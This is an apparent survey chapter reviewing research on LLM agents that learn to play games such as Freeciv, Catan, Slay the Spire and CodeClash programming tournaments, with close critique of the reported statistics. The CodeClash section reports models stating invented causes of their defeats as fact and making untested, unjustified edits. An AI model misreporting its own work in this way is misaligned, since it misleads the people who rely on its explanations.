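Finding the right memory can be difficult even in a tiny game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested GPT-5 nano at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. When the scaffold indexed memories by the raw board, it almost always found a stored match. When it indexed them by a verbal description, it sometimes missed the match because descriptions of the same board varied, and the agent drew fewer games. Raw boards work well in tic-tac-toe because the same positions recur, but in Diplomacy they almost never do, so an agent has to judge which stored positions are similar.

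Adding a record of the current game may help. EpicStar, the StarCraft II agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), combines retrieved episodes with a working memory of the game in progress. It played worse against the built-in opponents when it used only retrieved episodes, and also when the two kinds of memory could not influence each other.

### Revising a strategy and searching with it

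Light, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Strategist*, had GPT-3.5 revise an explicit strategy instead of collecting examples. They describe all the strategies as text, but only those for conversation are ordinary prose. Each is a worksheet of questions that the model answers before it speaks. A strategy for moves is a short Python function that estimates how well each player will do from a given position. This second kind fits better with the view that agents should write code, so most of the results from *Strategist* are weak evidence for lessons in words.

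The function doesn't choose moves by itself. Monte Carlo tree search uses it to look ahead, by running many simulated lines of play from the current position. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves it has already tried, choosing at each point the action a with the highest value of Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).
2. It continues until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
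3. The scoring function estimates the value of that position. (Older versions of the method play random moves to the end of the game instead.)
4. The search passes the estimate back along the path and updates the average value of every action on it.

Here Q(a) is the average value of the action so far, P(a) is a prior guess at how likely it is to be the right choice, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all actions, and C is a constant. Suppose a player has tried one card in 20 simulations, with an average value of 0.6, and another card in two, with an average of 0.5. With C = 1 and P = 0.5 for both, the first card scores 0.71 and the second 1.28, so the next simulation tries the second. As the counts grow, the bonus for rarely tried actions shrinks, and most simulations go to the strongest ones. When cards or roles are hidden, the search averages over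 the possibilities according to the player's beliefs.

The search also supplies feedback for self-evolution. If the function rates a position as good but looking ahead suggests it is bad, the function probably contains a mistake. The scaffold selects the positions with the largest disagreements, prompts GPT-3.5 for ideas, such as a penalty for having few cards left, and adds them to a queue. Another call applies one idea to one strategy, and the new version plays a tournament against other strategies from the same process. The idea's score then goes up or down depending on how much the strategy improved. To choose the next idea, the scaffold uses z + c√(ln N / n), where z is the idea's average improvement, n is the number of times it has been tried, N is the total number of trials for all ideas and c is a constant. This favours ideas that have worked before or have had few trials.

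Light and colleagues tested the method on two games. They compared *Strategist* with four other ways of revising strategies, with each method producing the same number of new versions. In the Game of Pure Strategy, two players bid cards from identical hands to win point cards. *Strategist*'s functions beat their opponents by an average of 1.5 points, while the runner-up averaged about 0.1. In Avalon, a game of secret roles, a good team tries to complete quests while hidden evil players sabotage them. *Strategist*'s functions won 59% of these games, against 55% for the runner-up, a gap well within the reported spread.

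To test the learning itself, Light and colleagues compared the first functions with those produced after 20 and 40 rounds of improvement. The later functions played better and gained more from extra search.

The comparisons with other players are less clear. *Strategist* won 52.5% of games, give or take 2.5 points, against ReAct, a simple agent that reasons before each move. It also beat two adapted reinforcement learning systems, but all sides had only a few hundred practice games, and reinforcement learning usually needs far more. In 30 games of Avalon, each with one person and five *Strategist* agents, the people won 36.7% and the agents 33.3%. With so few games, either side could be considerably better.

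The best evidence about written lessons comes from the worksheets. The worksheet for Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil but must hide it, improved by 0.88 on a scale from −2 to 2. The other revision methods gained between 0.37 and 0.62. However, these scores are other LLM agents' ratings of how suspicious the speaker sounded, and don't show whether Merlin's team won more games.

### A post-mortem after every game

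*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons written in ordinary prose in a much larger game, Freeciv, an open-source relative of Civilization in which a player founds cities, researches technologies, negotiates and fights. The agent used Doubao-Seed-1.8 as its base model and played games of up to 150 turns against two built-in computer opponents.

After each game, the model reads a condensed record and writes a post-mortem that attributes the main successes and failures to particular decisions and recommends changes. Before the next game, in a separate call, it reads up to four recent post-mortems and writes a strategic guide, noting which revisions helped and which problems keep coming back. During the game, the model uses this guide whenever it sets new goals.

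SAGA's comparison with five other LLM agents does not test this learning, because all six agents played without lessons from earlier games. Over ten games each on the same map, SAGA averaged 60.7 points and the others between 35.4 and 47.8. Its lead was statistically significant against three of the five, but not against the two strongest, CoS and HIMA. Its clearest advantage was in constructing buildings, where it averaged 16.3 and the others at most 7.5.

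Jin and colleagues then attached the same learning process to every agent and had each play five games in a row.

| Agent | Mean of ten games without lessons (standard deviation) | First game of five | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 60.7 (14.0) | 57 | 90 |
| CoS | 47.8 (20.3) | 35 | 80 |
| HIMA | 43.7 (22.3) | 31 | 81 |
| EpicStar | 35.4 (21.5) | 23 | 17 |

SAGA finished highest, but CoS and HIMA gained more, so the post-mortems also helped agents they weren't designed for. EpicStar got worse, which Jin and colleagues attribute to its failure to retrieve relevant memories.

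All four agents started below their own ten-game averages, which exaggerates their gains. Measured from those averages, SAGA gained 29 points, CoS 32 and HIMA 37. Their fifth-game scores were about 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations above what each agent scored without lessons. One such result could be luck, but three out of four are harder to attribute to luck. Scores also rose and fell between the first and fifth games, so stopping after four or six games might have given a different result.

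Jin and colleagues repeated the five-game series with SAGA on four maps. On every map, the agent had a higher score, more military strength, and more cities and buildings in the fifth game than in the first, although the sizes of these gains appear only in charts. If the lessons had no effect, the fifth score would be higher on all four maps by chance about one time in 16. They conclude that the lessons transfer to different maps. But each series seems to have stayed on one map, in which case the agent may partly have learned where to build on that map.

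People also supplied some of the strategy. The post-mortem prompt lists eight topics to examine, including excessive military spending and slow expansion, and specifies that the advice should move from founding cities to defence and then to basic infrastructure. The model had to work out which of these problems applied, but it didn't have to work out the general principles of good play.

### Stored skills in Slay the Spire 2

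In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reading written strategy from the ability to write it. In Slay the Spire 2, a player fights a series of battles with a deck of cards and adds cards along the way. For each decision, the scaffold builds a new prompt from instructions, rules, summaries of earlier games and "skills", short strategic guides included only when they apply.

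At the lowest difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro won three of ten games with a basic prompt, four with the full prompt but no skills or memories, and six once skills were added. The skills therefore account for two of the three extra wins. Adding summaries of earlier games left the total at six.

Ten games per version are too few to establish a rise in win rate from 30% to 60%. Two versions with the same true win rate of 45% would differ by three or more wins about a quarter of the time. Cheng and colleagues put the plausible range at 11% to 60% for the basic version and 31% to 83% for the version with skills, and they describe the result as directional only. They would need about 40 games per version to have a good chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

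The result would be weak evidence about self-evolution even with more games, because people wrote the skills or their templates, and the skills stayed fixed during the test. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper on another agent for the game, describes a similar case in which a system called DemoEvolve used human demonstrations to guide changes to an agent's scaffold. The average floor the agent reached rose from 18.17 to 28.83 on game seeds reserved for testing.

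Cheng and colleagues tested something closer to self-evolution in another set of runs, in which the agent wrote new memories and skills after each game and moved up a difficulty level after each win. The highest level attempted ranged from 6 to 8 in these runs and from 2 to 4 in runs where the agent didn't write new memories and skills, though this measure depends partly on luck and the number of games.

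The skills and memories, which came from Gemini's games, also didn't help every model. They raised the average score of Qwen 3.6 27B from 14.6 to 26.9 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any of its five games with or without them. Newer models have since done much better at the lowest difficulty. In late 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that leading models won over 90% of games at that setting in Slay the Spire and its sequel, and up to 20% at the hardest.

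### Long games and forgotten plans

The main objection to keeping the model as the player is that it must read the game state every turn and work out again what it was trying to do. In Freeciv, a full description can exceed 15,000 tokens late in the game, and one line of advice about libraries is easily lost in it. Belle and colleagues point out that training teaches language models to produce text that fits what came just before, rather than to choose moves that pay off a hundred turns later. *DSGBench* (2025), a test of LLM agents in several strategy games, found that the agents had trouble balancing long-term goals against immediate demands and often lost track of important earlier events.

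Defenders answer that the agent doesn't have to read everything. SAGA's planner starts from a short summary and requests details about cities, armies or technology when it needs them. Without those requests, its average score fell from 60.7 to 30.9. Cheng and colleagues kept the main message for each decision at about 5,000 tokens. They also tested two public agents that send the model the growing history of the game, and this history reached about 500,000 tokens in the worst run. Both agents lost all five of their games. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the agents differed in many other ways and one of them often sent invalid commands.

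Another answer is to store the plan outside the model. SAGA sets goals every six turns, such as producing three settlers within ten turns, and checks progress towards them. Separate model calls handle cities, research, the army and other areas, so an attack can change the military plan without stopping work on a market. When Jin and colleagues removed the regular goals and reviews, the score fell to 45.1 and the number of technologies fell from 13.4 to 5.9.

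Search avoids the problem in a different way. *Strategist* looks ahead again from each position with the same scoring function, so it doesn't need to store its plan for a move. But this requires a fast simulator and a scoring function written in code.

These are good reasons to think that a language model can play a long game. They give less support to the claim that written lessons are enough, because people designed the summaries, goals and search, and these stayed the same while the lessons changed. When SAGA used a weaker base model, GPT-4o-mini, its scores over five games on a map with few resources were 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35. According to Jin and colleagues, the post-mortems were right about the overspending on the army, but the model couldn't reliably act on the advice.

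### Whether newer models learn more from their notes

The most direct way to test whether stronger models learn more from experience is to have an agent play the same game repeatedly. *EvoTest* did this with text adventures and found that existing methods based on reflection or memory struggled to improve between attempts. Its own method rewrites both the prompt and the memory after each attempt.

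Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have studied in training. The game has 21 possible objectives. A model plays ten times and can take notes, and its score is the better of its last two games. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 games. An outside audit that month found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in place.

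By October the results had changed. Epoch AI compared ten-game runs with two-game runs, in which the model had no chance to practise and knew that both games counted. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with the longer run, and other leading models gained two to three. This is the best evidence so far that stronger models can learn from their own notes, with little help from the scaffold in organising them. Epoch AI also tried 18-game runs, but dropped them because the extra games had little effect.

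## The view that the agent should write code that plays

The agents for Diplomacy and Freeciv call a language model throughout every game, and much of their scaffolding is there to stop the model from losing track of its plan. Other researchers prefer to use the model between games. The model uses the results of earlier games to write a program, which then plays without calling the model.

A rule written in code applies at every turn. For example, an instruction to save ore and grain for the first city becomes a few lines that block any other use of them until the player has a city. The program follows the rule even when it is a mistake, but a mistake that happens in every game is easier to find than an occasional one.

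Programs also take little time and compute to test. Catanatron can run 600 games in less than a minute, although bots that search ahead take longer. A prompted player that makes 80 decisions a game would need 48,000 model calls for the same test. The program file carries what the agent has learned into the next cycle, and the old version can serve as an opponent for the new one.

The drawback is that the model has to put its judgement into code before the game starts. The program has only the rules and formulas its author included, so it lacks a prompted model's ability to respond to a position that nobody expected. Whether writing code is still worthwhile depends on how well models write such programs, and the first Catan experiments were not encouraging.

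### HexMachina and its 54% win rate

In October 2025, Belle and colleagues revised their Catan paper around a new system called HexMachina. Unlike AgentEvolver, the code-writing team in the June version, HexMachina learns the simulator's interface and improves its strategy in separate phases. In the discovery phase, it explores the simulator without documentation and writes an adapter, a layer of code that makes the simulator easier to use. An adapter might include a function that lists the free building sites and the resources each would produce. In the strategy phase, HexMachina writes a player, tests it in simulated games and revises its code. If a working adapter prevents most of the crashes that used up AgentEvolver's cycles, more cycles can go into strategy.

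Belle and colleagues report that HexMachina's players won 54% of their games against AlphaBeta, and that the system outperformed prompted players and a version without the discovery phase. They also ran ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system, and conclude that isolating the strategy work improved performance. The abstract doesn't give scores for these comparisons, the number of games behind the 54%, the base model or the number of evolution cycles.

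The number of games matters because 54% is close to 50%. For a win rate near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of games. It takes about 600 games to shrink that margin to 4 percentage points, the gap between 54% and 50%. With 100 games, a result of 54% would be compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 64%.

Even the bottom of that range is far above the June agents' win rates, which were at most 10%. Unless the sample was tiny, this means HexMachina's players were roughly as good as AlphaBeta, but it doesn't show that they were better.

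Matching AlphaBeta may also be easier than it sounds. AlphaBeta's code is part of Catanatron, and the Researcher role in the June experiments could read Catanatron's files and search the web. A copy of AlphaBeta would win about half its games against the original, and a copy with slightly better weights might win 54%. Belle and colleagues describe HexMachina as learning from scratch, but the win rate alone doesn't show how much of its players' strategy, if any, came from existing code.

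### Why evolved prompts did better in June

In the June paper's main table, the evolved prompts outscored the evolved programs with every base model, although in the appendix the programs are slightly ahead with two of the three. Even if the main table is right, the two designs started very differently. The prompted player began with everything Claude 3.7 already knew about Catan, and a new prompt only had to direct that knowledge, while the program began as an empty file. Across all iterations, the programs averaged between 431 and 598 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code. That is enough for some rules about what to build, but hardly for a detailed scoring function and a search.

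The June experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that ten cycles were too few for these models to write, from scratch, a program that played better than they did. It is weaker evidence about what they could have done with more cycles or a finished adapter.

HexMachina's better result could come from its new design, but other changes might also explain it. OpenAI's GPT-5, which is much better at programming than GPT-4o, came out in August 2025, between the two versions of the paper, so a change of base model could have made a large difference. More cycles would also help, since each one can build on code that already works. Running AgentEvolver with HexMachina's base model and number of cycles would show how much the design contributed. The ablations favour the new design, but without their scores it is hard to judge how much of the improvement the design explains.

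Experiments in other games give a clearer answer, because some of them use the same model as both player and programmer.

### Code that checks the model's moves

The smallest role for code is to stop a model from breaking the rules. In a chess competition between language models on the website Kaggle, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. Murphy (2026) reports in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* that 84% of the same model's moves were legal in a text version of chess. If its errors were independent, the model would make 20 legal moves in a row only about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03).

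In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code to prevent this. The model writes two Python functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. The scaffold runs them in ten copies of the game and stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move. It then passes up to five failures back to the model, which rewrites the code. Both functions need repair if the checking function approved an illegal move, but only the proposing function does if the checking function correctly called the move illegal.

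The system keeps earlier versions and chooses which one to revise next by Thompson sampling. This method draws a random but plausible score for each version, based on its results so far, and picks the highest. A version with 90% legal moves will usually be picked over one with 60%, but a version whose score is still uncertain is sometimes picked instead. The process stops when all moves are legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.

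During a game, the model proposes a move and the finished code checks it. If the move is illegal, the model receives a warning and tries again. In new test runs of 145 text games, the code allowed no illegal moves, even though Lou and colleagues had removed any lists of available moves from the game text. This measure would not detect code that also rejects some legal moves, such as castling in chess.

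Lou and colleagues then tested the combination in 16 two-player games, running 40 matches of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the code won 64.8% of its matches against the same model without it. It also won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, the code raised the smaller model's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.707.

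The checking code contains no strategy, so these gains come from following the rules. Some of language models' weak play is therefore easy to fix without replacing the model as the player. The gains would probably be smaller with the leading models of late 2026, if those models make fewer illegal moves.

### Programs that replace the model

Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete players for the 16 one-player games. Each version scored 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that followed the rules but earned no reward still scored 0.5, so the search would tend to keep it and improve its strategy. Writing a player took 89.4 rounds on average.

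The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, while the model that wrote them earned 0.673 when it played directly. The difference is large, but the model had dozens of rounds to develop each program and no practice at playing directly.

The result against a stronger model was close to even. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, averaged 0.844. It did better than the programs in five games, worse in three, and tied in eight. It played each game only five times. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings cost about $640.

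Lou and colleagues did not try this in two-player games, which they consider much harder. A good move depends on what the opponent will do, and working that out usually requires a search during the game. Murphy, who also worked on *AutoHarness*, argues that programs that choose moves by a fixed formula can do well in simple settings, but that an opponent may change its play in ways the formula doesn't cover.

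This objection applies to Catan, but only to programs without search. The AlphaBeta program looks ahead, and *Strategist* combined a tree search with scoring functions written by GPT-3.5. An agent that writes only a list of building rules gives up search, one of the main advantages of code.

### Writing a simulator and searching in it

A search algorithm looks ahead by simulating the result of each move. Catanatron provides a simulator for Catan, but many games have none. Murphy describes a method in which a language model writes the simulator, called a code world model. This program takes a position s and an action a and returns the next position s′, or the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each possible next position.

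The method works as follows:

1. The language model reads the rules and some records of play, and writes a first version of the simulator.
2. Each recorded move becomes a test. The scaffold gives the program the position and action from the record, and checks whether it returns the position that followed in the real game.
3. The model receives a description of the failed tests and revises the code. The score of a version is the number of tests it passes.
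4. When the simulator is good enough, Monte Carlo tree search uses it to choose moves, on the assumption that the opponent plays by the same method.

Playing every simulated game to the end is slow, so the language model also writes functions that estimate how good a position is. There are no correct answers to test these estimates against, so the system generates several functions and picks one through a tournament.

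Under this method, the language model translates the rules into code and the search works out the strategy, so the model doesn't need to know how to win. This division of work is attractive because errors in the coded rules are much easier to detect than errors in strategy. For example, if the program leaves a mark off a tic-tac-toe board, the failed test shows which square is wrong.

Hidden cards make the method much harder. A poker player sees only part of the position, so the model must also write a function that guesses the hidden cards and actions from what the player has seen. The scaffold checks a guess by running it through the simulator and comparing the result with the player's observations. When the training records revealed the hidden cards, Murphy's slides show three wins, one draw and one loss across five games, apparently against Gemini choosing its own moves. Gin rummy was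 too difficult even with the cards revealed. When the cards stayed hidden in the records, the model needed hundreds of attempts to get the code right.

A faulty simulator can also pass its tests. Murphy gives the example of a game with a four-sided die and a program that rolls a six-sided one. Every recorded roll is between 1 and 4, which the program can also produce, so a test that checks only whether each roll is possible would miss the error, and the search would plan for fives and sixes that never occur. A better test measures how probable the recorded rolls are under the program. The correct program gives each roll a probability of 1/4 and the faulty one 1/6, so ten recorded rolls are about 58 times as probable under the correct program (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58).

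Murphy found that reliable simulators were also hard to write for the varied text games used in *AutoHarness*. A function that only checks whether a move is legal is much easier to write, because it doesn't have to predict the rest of the position.

### Games that do not wait

In Catan, a slow player wastes only time and money, but in many video games the action continues while the player thinks. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that play such games directly with programs that agents write to play them. Both received only images of the screen and acted through the keyboard and mouse.

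For direct play, Qiu and colleagues had the model plan actions in batches. The game carries out each batch from a queue while the model examines recent images and writes the next one. If a reply takes L seconds, the queue must hold at least L seconds of actions when the model starts to think, and the new batch must last another L seconds, until the next reply arrives. The model therefore has to plan at least 2L seconds beyond the last image it saw.

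They tested this with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. In its best setting, a reply typically took effect after six seconds, so the model had to plan about 12 seconds ahead. Some replies were late or invalid, and the queue was empty 43% of the time.

A finished program can respond almost immediately. Qwen3.8-27B wrote one for the number puzzle 2048 that read the board from the screen and chose a move in about 5 milliseconds, while the game accepted one action every 200 milliseconds.

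In *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026), a team of LLM agents built a simulator, practice opponents and a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player game in which people buy cards from a random shop and the cards then fight automatically. On the study's own set of test decisions, the agents' player got 91% right, and the best language model playing directly got 63%. With one second for each decision, as in a live game, the agents' player got 90% and the language models got at most 26%, so its lead grew from 28 percentage points to at least 64.

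These results support the idea that models are better at building game-playing systems than at playing, but they don't come from self-evolving code alone. A person set the goals and settled unclear rules. According to Qiu and colleagues, the player was also trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, so its play depended on practice games as well as on the code the agents wrote.

### One model as player and as programmer

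The cleanest comparison comes from another of Qiu and colleagues' tests, in which Qwen3.8-27B did both jobs. It chose actions during the game as a player, and as a programmer it wrote a program to play the game, watched recordings of how the program did, and revised it. The test used one demanding task from each of 31 browser games in the GameWorld collection. The score is the percentage of progress towards the task's goal, such as a target number of points.

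Writing code led to more progress on 20 of the 31 tasks and less on eight. The two approaches tied on the other three.

| | Playing directly | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in each run | One | Up to eight (5.5 on average) |
| Length of each attempt | 180 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Maximum game time | 180 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Result that counts | The only attempt | The best attempt |
| Mean progress | 26.5% | 32.3% |
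| Mean of the best run of four on each task | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| Mean of the worst run of four on each task | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| Runs that completed the task | 11.3% | 14.5% |

The lead in mean progress is 5.84 percentage points (95% interval −1.60 to 13.15), so the true difference could be zero or slightly in favour of direct play.

The two conditions differed in more than the use of code. The direct player had one long attempt, which gave it more time to collect points but no earlier attempts to learn from. The programmer had several attempts, and only the best one counted. An evaluator hidden from the model scored the attempts, so an agent working alone would first have to identify which of its programs was best.

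In the same figures, the best of four direct attempts averaged 36.9%, more than the 32.3% for a single run of code development. This isn't an equal-budget comparison either, because four direct attempts take 720 seconds of play and a development run takes at most 480. But it shows that the programmer's lead could disappear if the direct player kept its best result.

The programmer also had far more time to think. A direct player that writes a typical reply of 375 tokens every six seconds produces roughly 11,000 tokens in an episode, while the programmer could write up to 256,000. Much of this difference is inherent to the approach, since a model writing a program can think without the game running. Even so, a fairer test would give the direct player eight one-minute attempts, let it write notes between them and count its best result.

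Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the programmer was helped by the recording it started with in the main version, which showed another model playing the game for up to a minute. When the programmer started with only a single image, its mean progress was nearly the same, at 32.26%, but it completed 11.3% of the tasks, no more than the direct player.

Their larger comparison has a wider gap but is harder to interpret. Across all 170 GameWorld tasks, programs written by Qwen3.8-27B averaged 47.8% progress, while RTC-2B, a much smaller model that they had trained to play games, averaged 30.9% playing directly. The programs' lead was largest in puzzles (70.8% against 35.7%) and smallest in platform games (28.8% against 22.8%). RTC-2B was much weaker at puzzles than Qwen3.8-27B when both played directly, so part of the lead in puzzles probably comes from the difference in model size.

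Changing a direct player's weights is another way to improve it, but it achieved little in the one game where Qiu and colleagues tried it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led further training of RTC-2B for Stack, a game about dropping blocks onto a tower. The average height rose from 1.75 to 3.25 layers, far short of the goal of 30. A hand-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 simulated games, although its author knew how the simulator drew the blocks.

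### Consistent programs from an inconsistent programmer

A program follows its rules consistently, but the process that produces it can vary widely. In the 31-task comparison, the agent that wrote code had worse worst runs and much better best runs than the agent that played directly. A poor early choice can shape every later revision, and a program based on a misreading of the screen may achieve nothing.

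Qiu and colleagues therefore asked how best to use a larger budget. Across all 170 tasks, one run of code development averaged 47.8% progress. The best of two separate runs averaged 57.8%, the best of three 62.4% and the best of four 65.2%. They also tried a team of four copies of the model, which reviewed one another's programs and recordings halfway through. With the same limits on attempts and tokens as the four separate runs, the team reached 59.8%, less than the best of those runs, though the researchers tested only one review schedule.

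The reviews did help in some cases. In a Snake task with a goal of six apples, one copy of the model wrote programs that tracked the snake's head from the pixels and estimated where it would go next. Its first four programs collected 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples. After each attempt, its own analysis led only to repairs, such as changing how the program judged direction and how much room it left around obstacles, although the method didn't suit the game. It then reviewed another copy's program, which tracked the snake on a grid and planned a path to each apple. Its next program used that approach and collected all six apples.

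## The view that models misread their own defeats

Sceptics saw the model that kept repairing an unsuitable Snake program as typical. If models usually misread their defeats, a role such as AgentEvolver's Analyzer mostly supplies guesses.

The Catan scores don't show whether the explanation behind a change was right. Better evidence comes from two tournaments in which models write game-playing programs, see the results of each round, and revise their programs before the next. In the larger one, CodeClash, researchers also checked the models' claims about their defeats.

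### How a CodeClash tournament works

Yang, Lieret and colleagues had eight language models compete in six programming games in *CodeClash* (November 2025, revised May 2026). In BattleSnake, each program steers a snake around an 11-by-11 board, and the last snake alive wins. In Core War, small programs that share a computer memory try to make each other crash. In RobotRumble, teams of robots fight on a grid. The other games are poker, RoboCode (a tank game) and Halite (a contest for territory).

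The models were all released in 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4; OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder; and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

A tournament between two models has 15 rounds, each with an edit phase and a competition phase. In the edit phase, each model works on its own folder of code, using up to 30 steps and one dollar's worth of computation. The folder starts with the game's documentation, the software for running games and a simple working program. In the competition phase, the two programs play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the one with the better results wins the round. If only one program runs, it wins automatically. The scaffold then copies the game logs into both folders before the next edit phase.

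A model keeps nothing from earlier rounds except the files in its folder, and it can't see its rival's program. Its instructions suggest analysing the logs, testing new versions and keeping notes, but it can ignore these suggestions. The eight models form 28 pairs, and each pair played 10 tournaments of 15 rounds in each of six games, for a total of 25,200 rounds.

Learning from defeat should in one way be easier in CodeClash than in the Catan experiments. Each round has 1,000 games, so luck has little effect on who wins, and the logs contain many examples of whatever went wrong. But the scaffold doesn't select the best version, which makes learning harder. *Promptbreeder* and *AutoHarness* compare versions by score, so harmful changes tend to be discarded. In CodeClash the newest program always plays, so the model has to notice for itself when a change has made the program worse.

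### Edits without evidence

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge to review the records of the edit phases. The judge first decided whether anything the model had seen could justify its edit. For this step, it was given the model's commands and their output but not the model's stated reasons, so that a persuasive explanation couldn't affect the verdict. A test in which the new version beat the old one counted as a justification, but a low win rate didn't, because it doesn't show what to change.

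By this standard, six of the eight models made edits with no basis in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. The two Claude models had a basis for most of their edits. The most common fault was reading too little of the logs. Most models had logs of hundreds or thousands of games, but stopped after the first lines of one file or only calculated their win rate in the last round.

The judge also looked for invented causes of defeat, such as a model stating as fact that it lost game 7 by hitting a wall when it had seen only that it lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made at least one such claim in more than 17% of rounds on average. In BattleSnake, the rate was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4. A BattleSnake log records the board turn by turn, so its opening lines show where the snakes started but not how one of them died. Models often read only those lines before explaining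 a death.

The third check was whether models tested their changes, either by playing games with the new version or by running a smaller test of the altered code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in about 20%. The judge counted rounds without a significant edit as both justified and tested, so the true rates for actual edits are somewhat lower.

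Three of the researchers answered the same questions as the judge for 100 edit phases. The judge agreed with their majority in 91% of cases on justification, 88% on invented causes and 94% on testing. When they disagreed about invented causes, it was more often the judge that reported one. This makes the rates of invented causes too high, although Yang and colleagues interpret it as making their rates conservative. Given the 88% agreement, the correction is probably modest, and it doesn't affect the figures on missing justification and testing.

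Difficulty using the computer doesn't explain the results either. More than 85% of the models' commands ran successfully, and when one failed, the next succeeded more than 80% of the time.

### Poor analysis and good results

Among the four models with the clearest figures, those that misread their defeats most often did not tend to have the lowest ratings. If misreading defeats badly hurt performance, those models should have lost most often. The table uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

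| Model | Overall rating | Rounds with unjustified edits | Rounds with tested changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | Under half | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | Over 65% | 50% |
| o3 | 1343 | Almost 80% | About 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | Over 65% | About 20% |

The model o3 rarely had evidence for its edits and rarely tested them, yet it ranked third of eight models, 120 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which had evidence for most of its edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating in BattleSnake, even though it invented causes for its losses in nearly half of its rounds of that game.

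One explanation, which fits the sceptical view, is that a model can improve a program without understanding why it lost. From its training, o3 may know that a good snake avoids areas too small for its body, and it can add that rule without opening a log. The judge would call the edit unjustified even though it was a good one. Because the ratings combine early and late rounds, o3 could also have earned its rating by writing strong programs in the first round and gained little afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tested its changes most often, won more as tournaments went on, while GPT-5 won less.

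To test whether better information helped, Yang and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a copy of their rival's latest program before each edit phase. GPT-5 opened it in only 12.8% of rounds, and its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points. Gemini opened it in about half, and its share fell by 5.5 points.

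These changes are partly linked, because when three models play only each other, one can win more only if another wins less. Each model also played only 20 tournaments. (The main text says the test used Core War, but the appendix says Halite, which fits the results better because GPT-5 was already the strongest of the three at it.) Even so, constant access to the opponent's code gave Claude no visible advantage, which suggests a lack of information wasn't its main problem.

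### Recovery after a loss

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those right after a loss. For o3, the rate dropped from 65% to 26%. After five losses in a row, Claude won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models cannot reconsider a failing strategy or adapt to an opponent.

Some of this drop would occur even if the code never changed. Suppose a player has a 92% chance of winning each round in three quarters of its tournaments and an 8% chance in the rest, where its opponent is much stronger. It wins 71% of rounds overall. Most of its losses come from the hard tournaments, so after a loss its chance of winning the next round is only about 25%, and after five losses it is about 8%. These figures are close to Claude's, although the player in the example neither learns nor forgets.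 Real tournaments resemble the example in that, in most of the games, one side tended to win nearly all the rounds.

Because the opponent is also revising its program, a losing model may improve in every round and still lose if the winner improves as fast. The low recovery rates therefore show that the weaker program rarely overtakes the stronger one within 15 rounds. To find out whether the loser had improved, researchers would have to play its later programs against its earlier ones or against a fixed opponent.

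### Ladders of human-written programs

The opponents on the CodeClash ladders don't change. Yang and colleagues collected 58 public RobotRumble programs and 264 for Core War, all written by people, and ranked them by playing every pair. A model starts with the weakest program as its own and has seven rounds to beat the next one up. To advance, it must win at least three of the seven, including the last. Yang and colleagues describe this in the appendix as stricter than a majority, but three of seven is less than half. The model carries its code from one opponent to the next, and its score is the highest rank it beats in any of five runs.

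No model finished either ladder, but GPT-5 mini came close, defeating the program at rank 57 of 58 in RobotRumble and at rank 260 of 264 in Core War. The best Core War result with a different scaffold, which had more editing tools, was rank 262.

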